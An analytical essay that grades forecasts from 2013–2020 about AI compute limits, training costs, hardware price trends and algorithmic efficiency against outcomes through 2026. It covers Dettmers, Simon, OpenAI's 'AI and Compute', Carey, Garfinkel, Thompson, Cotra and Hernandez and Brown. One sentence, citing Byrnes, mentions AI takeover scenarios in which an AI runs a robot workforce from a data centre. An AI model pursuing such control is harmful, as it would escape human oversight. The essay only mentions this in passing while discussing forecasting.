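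Later in 2015, Dettmers himself published a method that cuts the traffic to a quarter by sending the changes as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

Batches cannot grow forever, since extra examples eventually add little to each step. Large language models are also too big for one chip. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes in 16-bit form, far more than a chip of 2020 could hold, so developers split the model as well as the data. They can put successive layers on different chips, which pass along only the intermediate results. In GPT-3 these are 12,288 numbers per token, or about 25 kilobytes. If two groups of chips each hold half the layers, each group does about 10 million FLOP for every byte that crosses between them. Splitting a single layer among chips takes much more traffic, so developers do that only within a server or rack.

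Chip makers built faster links for those short distances. Inside a rack of 72 B200-type chips, each chip can send 7,200 gigabits a second to the others, compared with 400 over the InfiniBand network that joined the servers of one B200 cluster on the June 2026 HPCG list. Developers keep the heaviest exchanges inside the rack and send the rest over slower cables between racks and buildings. Google spread the training of its first Gemini Ultra model over several data centres in 2023. One reason to spread training out is that few places can supply a gigawatt to one site.

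### The supporting claims

Dettmers backed his forecast with claims about particular technologies, and several of them were good.

| Claim in 2015 | Record | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Network links double in speed about every three years | InfiniBand went from 100 to 800 gigabits a second between 2015 and 2025, three doublings in ten years | right |
| Memory bandwidth is almost static, with one more gain to come from 3D memory | Nvidia's data-centre GPUs went from 288 gigabytes a second in 2013 to about 8,000 in 2024, but arithmetic sped up more | partly right |
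| Electricity is the biggest hurdle | Power limits where companies can build, but the largest sites use about 40 times as much as Tianhe-2 | partly right |
| Quantum tunnelling becomes relevant in 2016–2017 | Intel had already changed materials to stop one kind of tunnelling in 2007, and production gates are still too long for the other | wrong |
| Transistors shrink to little more than a handful of atoms from about 2025, and growth may slow | Density growth slowed, but production gates are still longer than 10 nm | partly right |
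| A $9 billion chip factory gets 7 to 10 percent dearer each year | This implies $19–26 billion by 2026, and TSMC budgeted about $65 billion for three in Arizona | right |

Dettmers doubted that anyone could justify a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer. Tianhe-2 drew 24 megawatts, which by his figures cost at least $65,000 a day. At the same price, a gigawatt costs about a billion dollars a year. Companies pay it because the chips on such a site cost many times more, and xAI installed gas turbines beside its Memphis data centres. Dettmers was thinking of government laboratories with fixed budgets and did not foresee companies that expected to earn the money back.

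### No exascale before 2020

Dettmers also cited TOP500's interview with Simon, *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*. In 2013, Simon predicted that before 2020 no computer would top the TOP500 with a LINPACK score above 1 exaflop/s. He bet $2,000 on it against Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. The widely expected date for an exaflop/s machine was 2019, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*.

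Simon was right. Frontier, at Oak Ridge in the United States, became the first exascale machine on the TOP500 list in June 2022. By June 2026 there were five (TOP500, 2026).

Simon's reasons were less sound. He said that the best systems of 2013 needed 1 to 2 megawatts per petaflop/s, so an exascale machine would need 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts, and that engineers had no large efficiency gains left to make. Frontier needed about 21 megawatts for 1.1 exaflop/s, around 50 times less power per unit of speed than the low end of his range. He also expected every machine in the top ten to use accelerators by 2015. Only four did, and LineShine, the leader in 2026, has none. He was right that the straight line on the chart of supercomputer speeds would bend, which is also why the 2037 date never made sense.

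### The AI claim

Dettmers's claim that the singularity is unlikely in this century is *not yet due*. He added in reply to comments that general human-level AI would take at least 100 years even if progress stayed exponential. The claim rests on the assumption that a machine needs about as much computing power as the brain. He called it "rather arrogant" to assume otherwise, since nobody understood how the brain learns.

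His later work provides some evidence against that assumption. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a method for adapting a model with 32 billion weights to a company's own software in a couple of GPU-days. Such a model uses about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to produce a token, so at 50 tokens a second it needs roughly 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, about 300 million times less than his estimate for the brain. He also raised a small model's score on a standard test of fixing software bugs from 0 to 24 percent, mostly by repairing the way it called its tools, without giving it more computing power. These results show that a machine can do skilled work with a tiny fraction of the computing power he estimated for the brain, but they don't settle how much general intelligence needs, because fixing bugs is a small part of what people do.

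Byrnes returned to the question in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he explained why it matters for more than the date. If controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs, an AI could not simply run a large workforce of robots from a data centre, and some AI takeover scenarios would no longer be plausible.

### The 2025 essay and the reply

In December 2025 Dettmers made a similar argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, this time without the brain estimate. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can, which he argued should include physical work. His new argument began with the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but fetching a number still means sending it across a distance, so memory takes up a growing share of every chip. A designer could easily put 10 exaflop/s on a chip, he wrote,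 but no memory could deliver data fast enough to keep up.

From this he concluded that GPUs had reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as matrix units, memory stacked beside the processor, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expected improvements from better-designed racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. Each equal step in AI performance needs a multiple of the previous step's computing power, and better GPUs had offset much of the added cost. Without them, costs would rise exponentially. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

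Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU software at Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu pointed out that recent training runs often achieved only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, and running finished models often achieved less than 10 percent. He added that existing models had been trained on older hardware, so the effect of clusters with 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs was still to come. The two later debated the question on a FirstMark podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*.

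Fu's point about unused speed is correct but limited. Going from 20 to 100 percent of peak would give a fivefold gain, a little over two doublings, and nobody reaches 100 percent. Using the spare speed would extend progress for a while, but it is not evidence that GPUs will keep improving.

Actual chip prices are a better test. Nvidia does not publish them, but a V100 sold for roughly $10,000 around 2018 and a B200 for $30,000 to $40,000. In 16-bit arithmetic, which both support, the V100 gave about 12.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar and the B200 gives 60 to 80 billion. The V100 already had stacked memory and matrix units, so most of the features that Dettmers called one-off cannot explain this fivefold or greater gain. In 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 at about $30,000 offers only about 1.4 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as the V100. Dettmers was therefore nearly right about general-purpose arithmetic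 but wrong about the kind that AI uses.

Nvidia's Rubin, launched the month after the essay, already looks like a meaningful improvement on the B200, though its real value will depend on its price and how much of its stated speed buyers can use. His forecast about scaling is not due until the end of 2027. The largest known training run of 2026 used only about twice the computing power of Grok 4. He expected this kind of slowdown, but shortages of chips and electricity could just as well have caused it.

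## Forecasts of 2017 and 2018 that cost would stop the growth of AI computing

Dettmers misjudged what companies would pay for chips and electricity. Other writers of the period asked what the largest training run cost, how fast that cost was rising, and when nobody would be able to pay it. That date depends partly on how quickly the price of computing falls, and in late 2017 it seemed to be falling more slowly than before.

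### How fast computing was getting cheaper

For about 25 years, the price-performance of computing had improved tenfold roughly every four years, or about 78 percent a year. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that the recent pace was a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years, or 15 to 26 percent a year.

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, used two methods to measure how fast computing speed per dollar was rising. First, it divided the peak 32-bit speeds of graphics cards and similar processors by their launch prices, taking most of the figures from Wikipedia. Second, it used archived price lists from Passmark, which runs speed tests on computer parts, and followed cards near the top of Passmark's best-value list, excluding the very best because they looked like errors. By the second measure, speed per dollar doubled every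 3.7 years, or rose tenfold in 12.

Neither source had clean data. Grace (2017), who announced the result, called the data a mess and the slowdown tentative. The pace was also steady from 2011 to 2017, so the slowdown appeared only in comparison with older figures that other people had measured differently.

Later estimates are faster:

| Estimate | Years for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| Long-run trend before 2017 | 4 |
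| AI Impacts, 2017 | 10–16 |
| Epoch AI researchers, 2022 | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | about 6 |

The 2022 figure comes from Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), which cites a doubling every 2.5 years. For the newest figure, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the width of the numbers, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using narrower numbers. Performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year, although it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's newest generation. The pace was the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar.

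The 2017 figure measured 32-bit arithmetic, for which speed per dollar kept rising slowly. It understated by about half how fast the price of AI computing would fall after 2017.

### "AI and Compute"

*AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018, reported that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. The increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, was 300,000-fold.

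OpenAI's researchers used the same two methods as Epoch AI. They counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated from the hardware, usually assuming it ran at 33 percent of peak speed. They aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

"AI and Compute", which OpenAI published in 2018, argued that the computing used in the largest AI training runs could keep growing at the same rate for several more years. The hardware for those runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural network chips to run finished models and could switch some of them to training. According to the paper, cost would eventually limit growth, but the limit was far off. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology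 officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing kinds of hardware.

The trend had already broken. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by OpenAI's count. GPT-3, published 31 months later, took about twice as much, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time implied a 550-fold increase. If the trend had continued for five more years, a training run would have used about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by the middle of 2023. GPT-4, released that March, used less than a thousandth of that, so Brockman's forecast was wrong.

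OpenAI's description of the period suggests why. Researchers used one to eight GPUs until 2014 and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016, after which new methods and faster links let them use far more at once. A field that starts with two gaming cards can multiply its hardware many times before it needs a large budget, but it can do that only once. AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual endpoint, because it made its own training data by playing millions of games against itself.

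### Carey's calculation

In the best-known reply, *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) accepted the trend and asked when it must end. The calculation required three numbers: the cost of the largest run so far, the growth rate of that cost, and the most that anyone could spend.

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. DeepMind had reportedly trained it on hardware that was worth up to $35 million and shared with other projects. At Google's public rental price, the final run alone would have cost $35 million, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that.

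To get the growth rate, he set the rising amount of computing against its falling price. If computing grows tenfold every *a* years and its price falls tenfold every *b* years, the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every

$$\frac{1}{1/a - 1/b} \text{ years}$$

Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which makes *a* about 0.97 years. For *b* he used a range from 4 years (the old trend) to 12 (the AI Impacts result), and calculated that cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. In his footnotes, he mistakenly entered 0.97 as tenfold steps per year instead of years per tenfold step. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which makes each of his dates a few months earlier.

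He assumed the US government would spend at most 1 percent of the country's economic output, or $200 billion, on one experiment, because the Manhattan Project had cost about 1 percent and the Apollo programme about 0.5 percent a year at its peak. He assumed a company would spend at most $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent a year on research and development.

| Who pays | Ceiling | Tenfold steps from $10 million | Years until the ceiling |
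|---|---|---|---|
| A company | $20 billion | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 |
| The US government | $200 billion | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 |
| The government, if new hardware made computing another 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 7.3 | 8.2–10.2 |

Rounding the first and last rows gives his conclusion that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years, that is, until sometime between 2022 and 2028. He stressed that it might stop sooner.

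The argument was right about the 3.4-month trend, but the trend ended long before any run came near $20 billion, so the ceilings did not end it. The largest known run grew about 3,100-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, doubling about every eight months, so readers who took the argument to mean that AI computing itself would stop growing were wrong.

Carey's method was sounder than his input. If the computing used doubles every eight months and its price falls tenfold every 5.8 years, his formula shows cost rising tenfold every 3.6 years. A company would then reach a cost of $20 billion in about 12 years, around 2030.

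Carey also compared the trend with the computation needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, which is about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a middling estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. If the trend had continued, developers would have used that much to train a model in early 2022. Grok 4's training came close in 2025. Carey argued that with that much computation, an AI should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can, if its learning method were as efficient as a person's and it had similar knowledge and data. The argument remains untested because no language model meets those conditions, since each learns from far more text than anyone could read. He suggested more firmly that AI with general human abilities was more than six years away in 2018, and he was right.

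### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

OpenAI had presented its trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a reply revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If computing had grown faster than people realized, each unit of it had contributed less to progress than they thought. If that growth was also unsustainable, progress should slow "pretty soon", and the systems at that point would be underwhelming. He compared AI with drug development, where spending has risen exponentially but the number of new drugs has not.

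Garfinkel was right that computing would grow more slowly. His claim about AI was wrong, though he called it a default reading and made it conditional on no major change to the status quo. Later models achieved more per FLOP than he had feared, and people were willing to pay for them.

### What the largest runs cost

Researchers usually define the cost of a training run as the cost of its energy plus a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of the hardware's working life the run used. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that, by this definition, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Epoch AI calculated that at this rate the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In November 2026, it put the growth in training costs higher, at 3.5-fold a year.

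Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Dividing that by the 3.5-fold annual growth in spending leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for cheaper computing, close to the 49 percent that Epoch AI measured from chip sales. Higher spending therefore accounts for a little over three-quarters of the doublings in training compute.

The most expensive run on record is still well below Carey's limits. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, which rise from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions. They have grown roughly tenfold in the little over three years since GPT-4. That is only about a doubling each year, slower than either trend line, though the estimates cover only some models. If the largest run now costs $500 million, the cost will reach $20 billion in 2029 at 3.5-fold annual growth, or in 2031 if it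 doubles each year.

However, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that it never released. Carey's starting figure included experiments, so the whole $5 billion is arguably the fairer comparison, although it covers a year's work on many models.

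### What companies spent on data centres

Companies exceeded the forecasters' expectations by the widest margin in their total spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives these yearly totals for the largest cloud companies, which spend most of the money on data centres and the machines in them:

| Year | Capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion |
| 2021 | $131 billion |
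| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion |

Other counts for 2026 are slightly lower because they include fewer companies. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. Carey had thought the US government could put at most about $200 billion into one AI experiment, and Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026. The four companies' total is more than 2 percent of US economic output, a larger share than the Manhattan Project or Apollo took, though some of it is spent abroad and some is unrelated to AI.

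Carey had also assumed that the government was the richest possible buyer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the hardware cost of the leading machines doubled every year and that companies came to own most of them.

The forecasters treated computing as an expense to be paid from research budgets, but it became an investment that earned money. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

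Even short-term forecasts of spending on AI have been too low. Between January and July 2026, Wall Street analysts raised their forecast of that year's capital spending on AI from about $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to figures compiled by Reuters (The Next Web, 2026).

### Thompson and colleagues on unaffordable progress

Two years after Carey, a group led by Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a related argument by asking how much more computing it takes to make a model better. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks and compared each model's accuracy with the computing it used.

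They first calculated the least computing that halving a model's error could take in theory. Error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. In the large networks they considered, the number of weights has to grow along with the examples, and the computing needed for training grows with the product of the two, so it rises at least 4 × 4 = 16 times. The measured increase on ImageNet was much larger. Computing rose with roughly the ninth power of accuracy (the inverse of the error rate) when they counted operations, and with the fourteenth when they estimated computing from the hardware. Halving the error thus took about 500 times the computing by the first measure and about 16,000 times by the second.

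The extrapolations used the steeper figure. Going from an error of 11.5 percent to 5 percent would take

$$(11.5/5)^{14} \approx 10^5$$

times as much computing, which would raise the cost of a run from about $1 million to $100 billion. With the ninth power, the same step would cost about $2 billion. An exponential curve, which fitted the data roughly as well, gave $10<sup>19</sup>. Estimates that range over ten orders of magnitude cannot support much of a forecast, and Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They used the figures to show how much more efficient the methods had to become.

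They concluded that progress along current lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". The economic part was *wrong* for the years since, in which developers paid for training runs more than a thousand times larger than GPT-3's. The claim that progress would need much more efficient methods was *partly right*. Better methods contributed a great deal, but developers used them alongside larger budgets, not in place of them. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Thompson co-wrote, reports that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the best scores still came from increasingly expensive models.

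### Cotra's spending assumptions

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, and when someone would be able to afford it. Her median date was 2050. In 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting events) answered related questions in a tournament, with about 30 answering each question on computing. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared their answers with Cotra's assumptions.

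| | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | hundreds of millions by mid-2026 |
| Time for that cost to double afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 12 months so far |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |

The forecasts in the last two rows concern decades to come, so they are *not yet due*, but both sides' forecasts look too slow so far. In the first row, Cotra's forecast was too high by perhaps a factor of two. The superforecasters' forecast was too low by a factor of ten or more, and Hadshar reported in 2023 that a run had already exceeded their figure for 2024.

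Many of the superforecasters multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Unlike them, Cotra had a reason to expect a jump in spending, because she asked how much a company would want to spend if it believed it could build a transformative model. When the tournament's organizers put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly.

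Cotra's own date now looks too late for a different reason. She badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, though she came close on spending and the price of computing, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of the forecast.

### Ceilings that still stand

The forecasters' point that spending cannot outgrow the economy forever still holds, and the companies are closer to a limit than they were in 2018. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70 percent a year since 2023, while the cash coming in from their businesses has grown 23 percent. Epoch AI projected that spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in that quarter, according to Fitzgerald. The four largest spenders had 70 percent less cash left over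 in the past 12 months than a year earlier. To keep increasing spending at this rate, the companies have to use savings, borrow or sell new shares.

Lenders may well provide the money for some time. A case study of Anthropic, listed in *The finances of AI*, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the next limit on AI computing. But growth of 70 percent a year would take the four companies' spending to about $6 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of today's US economy.

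In the analysts' forecasts that Vanguard collected, spending levels off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If they are right, the computing power that companies add each year would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.5-fold a year at the current pace instead of 2.5-fold. Developers could not then keep increasing their largest training runs fivefold a year for long. Forecasts of the same kind came out a third too low in January 2026.

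## What forecasters expected from better algorithms

When spending on chips levels off, AI can still improve through better algorithms, the procedures that programs follow. Thompson and colleagues thought in 2020 that it would have to improve this way. People had long asked whether algorithms could contribute that much. In 2010 a council of senior scientists told the US president that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* lists this remark as an example of the "bold claims" people make on the subject.

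### Grace's six domains

Katja Grace checked such claims against data in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covered logic puzzles, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning problems and machine learning. To estimate how much better algorithms had contributed, she usually took the total progress in a field and subtracted what faster computers alone would have achieved.

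Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players, for four decades. If doubling a computer's speed adds 50 points and speed doubles every two years, hardware explains 25 points a year and algorithms the other 25. Actual estimates of the gain from a doubling were noisy but consistent with an even split. The evidence was better for planning problems, because someone had run old and new versions of one commercial program on the same 1,852 problems, apparently on the same hardware. Some programs for solving planning problems had doubled in speed every year.

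Grace concluded that algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. She warned that this estimate was probably too high, since people tend to publish figures for problems where progress has been fast.

The part on machine learning was the weakest. It gave only accuracy scores, without separating the effects of hardware and algorithms, and most of the scores were improving more and more slowly. She quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had written in 2012 that software for vision and language tended to level off well below human ability. She also reprinted an email in which the neural network researcher Yann LeCun explained AlexNet's victory. He wrote that the method was his own "good old" one and that the success came from a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". AI Impacts later added a note that progress in machine learning had sped up since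 she gathered the data.

### What two surveys of experts found

In a survey run from late 2012 to 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Some had attended AI conferences that the two had organized or hosted, and others were members of a Greek AI association or among the 100 most cited authors in the field.

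| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine memory, reasoning and perception) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |

Neural networks and faster hardware were about four respondents apart, so the order in the middle of the table means little. The survey also didn't ask respondents to compare approaches. AlexNet had won its contest only weeks before the first invitations went out, and six in ten respondents still left neural networks off their lists.

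The question was about machines that can do most jobs, so the answers cannot be judged yet. But the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous datasets with very fast hardware, a combination of the answers ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. The approach at the top of the table has contributed much less so far.

In May and June 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences. According to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 of 1,634 replied. Some of them answered a more useful question about the past decade: how much less would AI have progressed if one of its inputs had grown more slowly? AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers, each from 59 to 71 people:

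| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Computing cost fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 40% |
| Half the funding | 40% |
| Half the research effort | 30% |

The typical respondent therefore thought that algorithms and cheaper hardware had mattered equally. The wording of the hardware question is odd in hindsight, because AI Impacts' own 2017 estimate implies that the price of computing had been falling only 4- to 10-fold per decade, so respondents may have been imagining a slowdown that had already happened.

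None of the five questions was about how much computing researchers used, though those on cost and funding were related to it, if only indirectly. The computing used in the largest training runs had grown about 4,000-fold between AlexNet and early 2016, mostly because developers used more chips for longer.

AI Impacts put a similar question to a larger group in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents now thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have hurt progress the most, and that less progress in algorithms or less research effort would have hurt it the least, though the differences were modest. So many people answered exactly 0 or 100 percent that some had probably misread the question.

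### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

None of these people had a good measurement of algorithmic efficiency for neural networks. To get one, researchers fix a level of performance and divide:

$$\text{efficiency gain} = \frac{\text{FLOP the old method needs}}{\text{FLOP the new method needs}}$$

Danny Hernandez, who had co-written "AI and Compute" in 2018, did this two years later with a colleague at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet as the fixed level. They trained newer networks until each one matched it, and counted

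$$\text{FLOP per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

where an epoch is one pass through all the training images. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet, a Google network from 2019, matched its accuracy after four, which is about 22 times fewer, and each epoch took half as many FLOP. The gain is 22 × 2 = 44. On AlexNet's own two graphics cards, a job of five and a half days would have shrunk to about three hours.

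The number of epochs can fall while the FLOP per epoch rises. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took about 2.6 times as many FLOP, so total training compute fell only 4.3-fold.

A 44-fold gain in seven years means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain. The 44-fold figure depends on how the networks were trained, though. AlexNet had reached almost its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks adjusted their weights during training, which alone often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

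A more basic limitation makes the figure too low. The count starts with the first network that reached the target, so it leaves out the advance that made the target reachable, such as AlexNet's improvement over earlier programs. As another example, Hernandez and Brown guessed that simply enlarging an early game-playing network until it could play Go like AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much computing or more.

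"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" multiplied the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in computing from "AI and Compute". It estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much effective compute in 2018 as in 2012, meaning compute adjusted for how efficiently the methods use it. Better algorithms supplied 4.6 of the 23 doublings, or a fifth. That is more than the three doublings Moore's law would have given in six years, but much less than developers gained by buying more chips.

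### Faster estimates for other tasks

Image recognition turned out to be a slow case. Hernandez and Brown themselves found a 61-fold gain in machine translation in only three years.

| Estimate | Task | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Images, at AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Translation | 6 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Images | 9 months (3.6 to 25) |
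| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14) |

The last two rows come from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Both groups fitted a statistical curve to published results instead of retraining old networks, and attributed to algorithms any improvement that growth in compute did not explain. This is a more careful version of Grace's subtraction. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, and they are wide. For language models, the estimated total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

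Grace's estimate that algorithmic gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains was too low if "hardware" means better chips. Algorithmic efficiency improved 44-fold while chips improved 11-fold, which is 5.5 doublings against 3.5, or about 160 percent. If "hardware" means all the compute that developers used, the language-model figures give roughly 60 percent, since compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and efficiency by a little over four. As a forecast for neural networks, her estimate was partly right, and much better than her data on machine learning gave reason to expect. The 2016 respondents also did well. In the Epoch AI growth rates that Astral Codex Ten cites, compute rose 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so algorithms account for about 46 percent of the doublings.

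### Who counted algorithms and who did not

Dettmers's 2015 calculation did not allow for better algorithms reducing the computing a machine needs to match the brain. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, algorithms alone would close his gap of 21 doublings in under 15 years, by about 2030, on 2015 hardware. This estimate is generous, because nobody knows whether a rate measured on language prediction applies to general intelligence. But a forecast of when machines will be as capable as people needs some figure for algorithmic progress, and omitting it amounts to assuming there will be none.

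Carey was more careful. He made his comparison with an 18-year-old depend on how efficiently the AI learned, but he did not estimate that efficiency. Horowitz asked for better algorithms but gave no rate of improvement either.

Cotra did include a rate of algorithmic progress, but it was too low and threw off her forecast. She began with Hernandez and Brown's estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or improved about 68 percent a year. She then lowered the rate to about 30 percent, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow problems with clear tests than they would on AI that transforms the economy. Astral Codex Ten notes that she said she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model. The measured rate was about 200 percent a year. Over six years, methods become about five times as efficient at 30 percent a year and about 730 times as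 efficient at 200 percent, a difference of about seven doublings, or 14 years of Moore's law.

Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with the big reductions in compute already made, while algorithms for the hardest tasks of the day still had a lot of room for improvement. Cotra had considered the difference between narrow and general tasks but adjusted for it in the wrong direction.

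### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates treat algorithms and compute as separate factors that multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested whether the two are separate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Neil Thompson, one of the group, had also worked on the 22,000-fold estimate.

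Most components saved less than half the compute. Starting from the kind of network that researchers used before 2017, all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding generous allowances from other studies for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

The group found most of the missing gain by training at several sizes. The older networks, called LSTMs, read text one word at a time, and the Transformer replaced them. To reach an easy level of accuracy, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. To reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much, and the gap kept widening with scale. Extended to the budgets of 2023, the switch to early Transformers was worth about 350-fold. Developers gained another 3.7-fold by learning to spend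 less of a large budget on extra weights and more on extra text, and the smaller improvements added 2.6-fold:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}400$$

This still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. A small error in the slope would also change the figure of 350 a great deal, because the group's largest network had only 29 million weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

If the result holds, a decade of better algorithms brought perhaps a 20-fold gain to someone training at the group's smallest scale, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years. For a company with a 2023 budget, the gain was about 3,400-fold. A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore meaningful only when the scale and the baseline are specified. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary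 Transformers.

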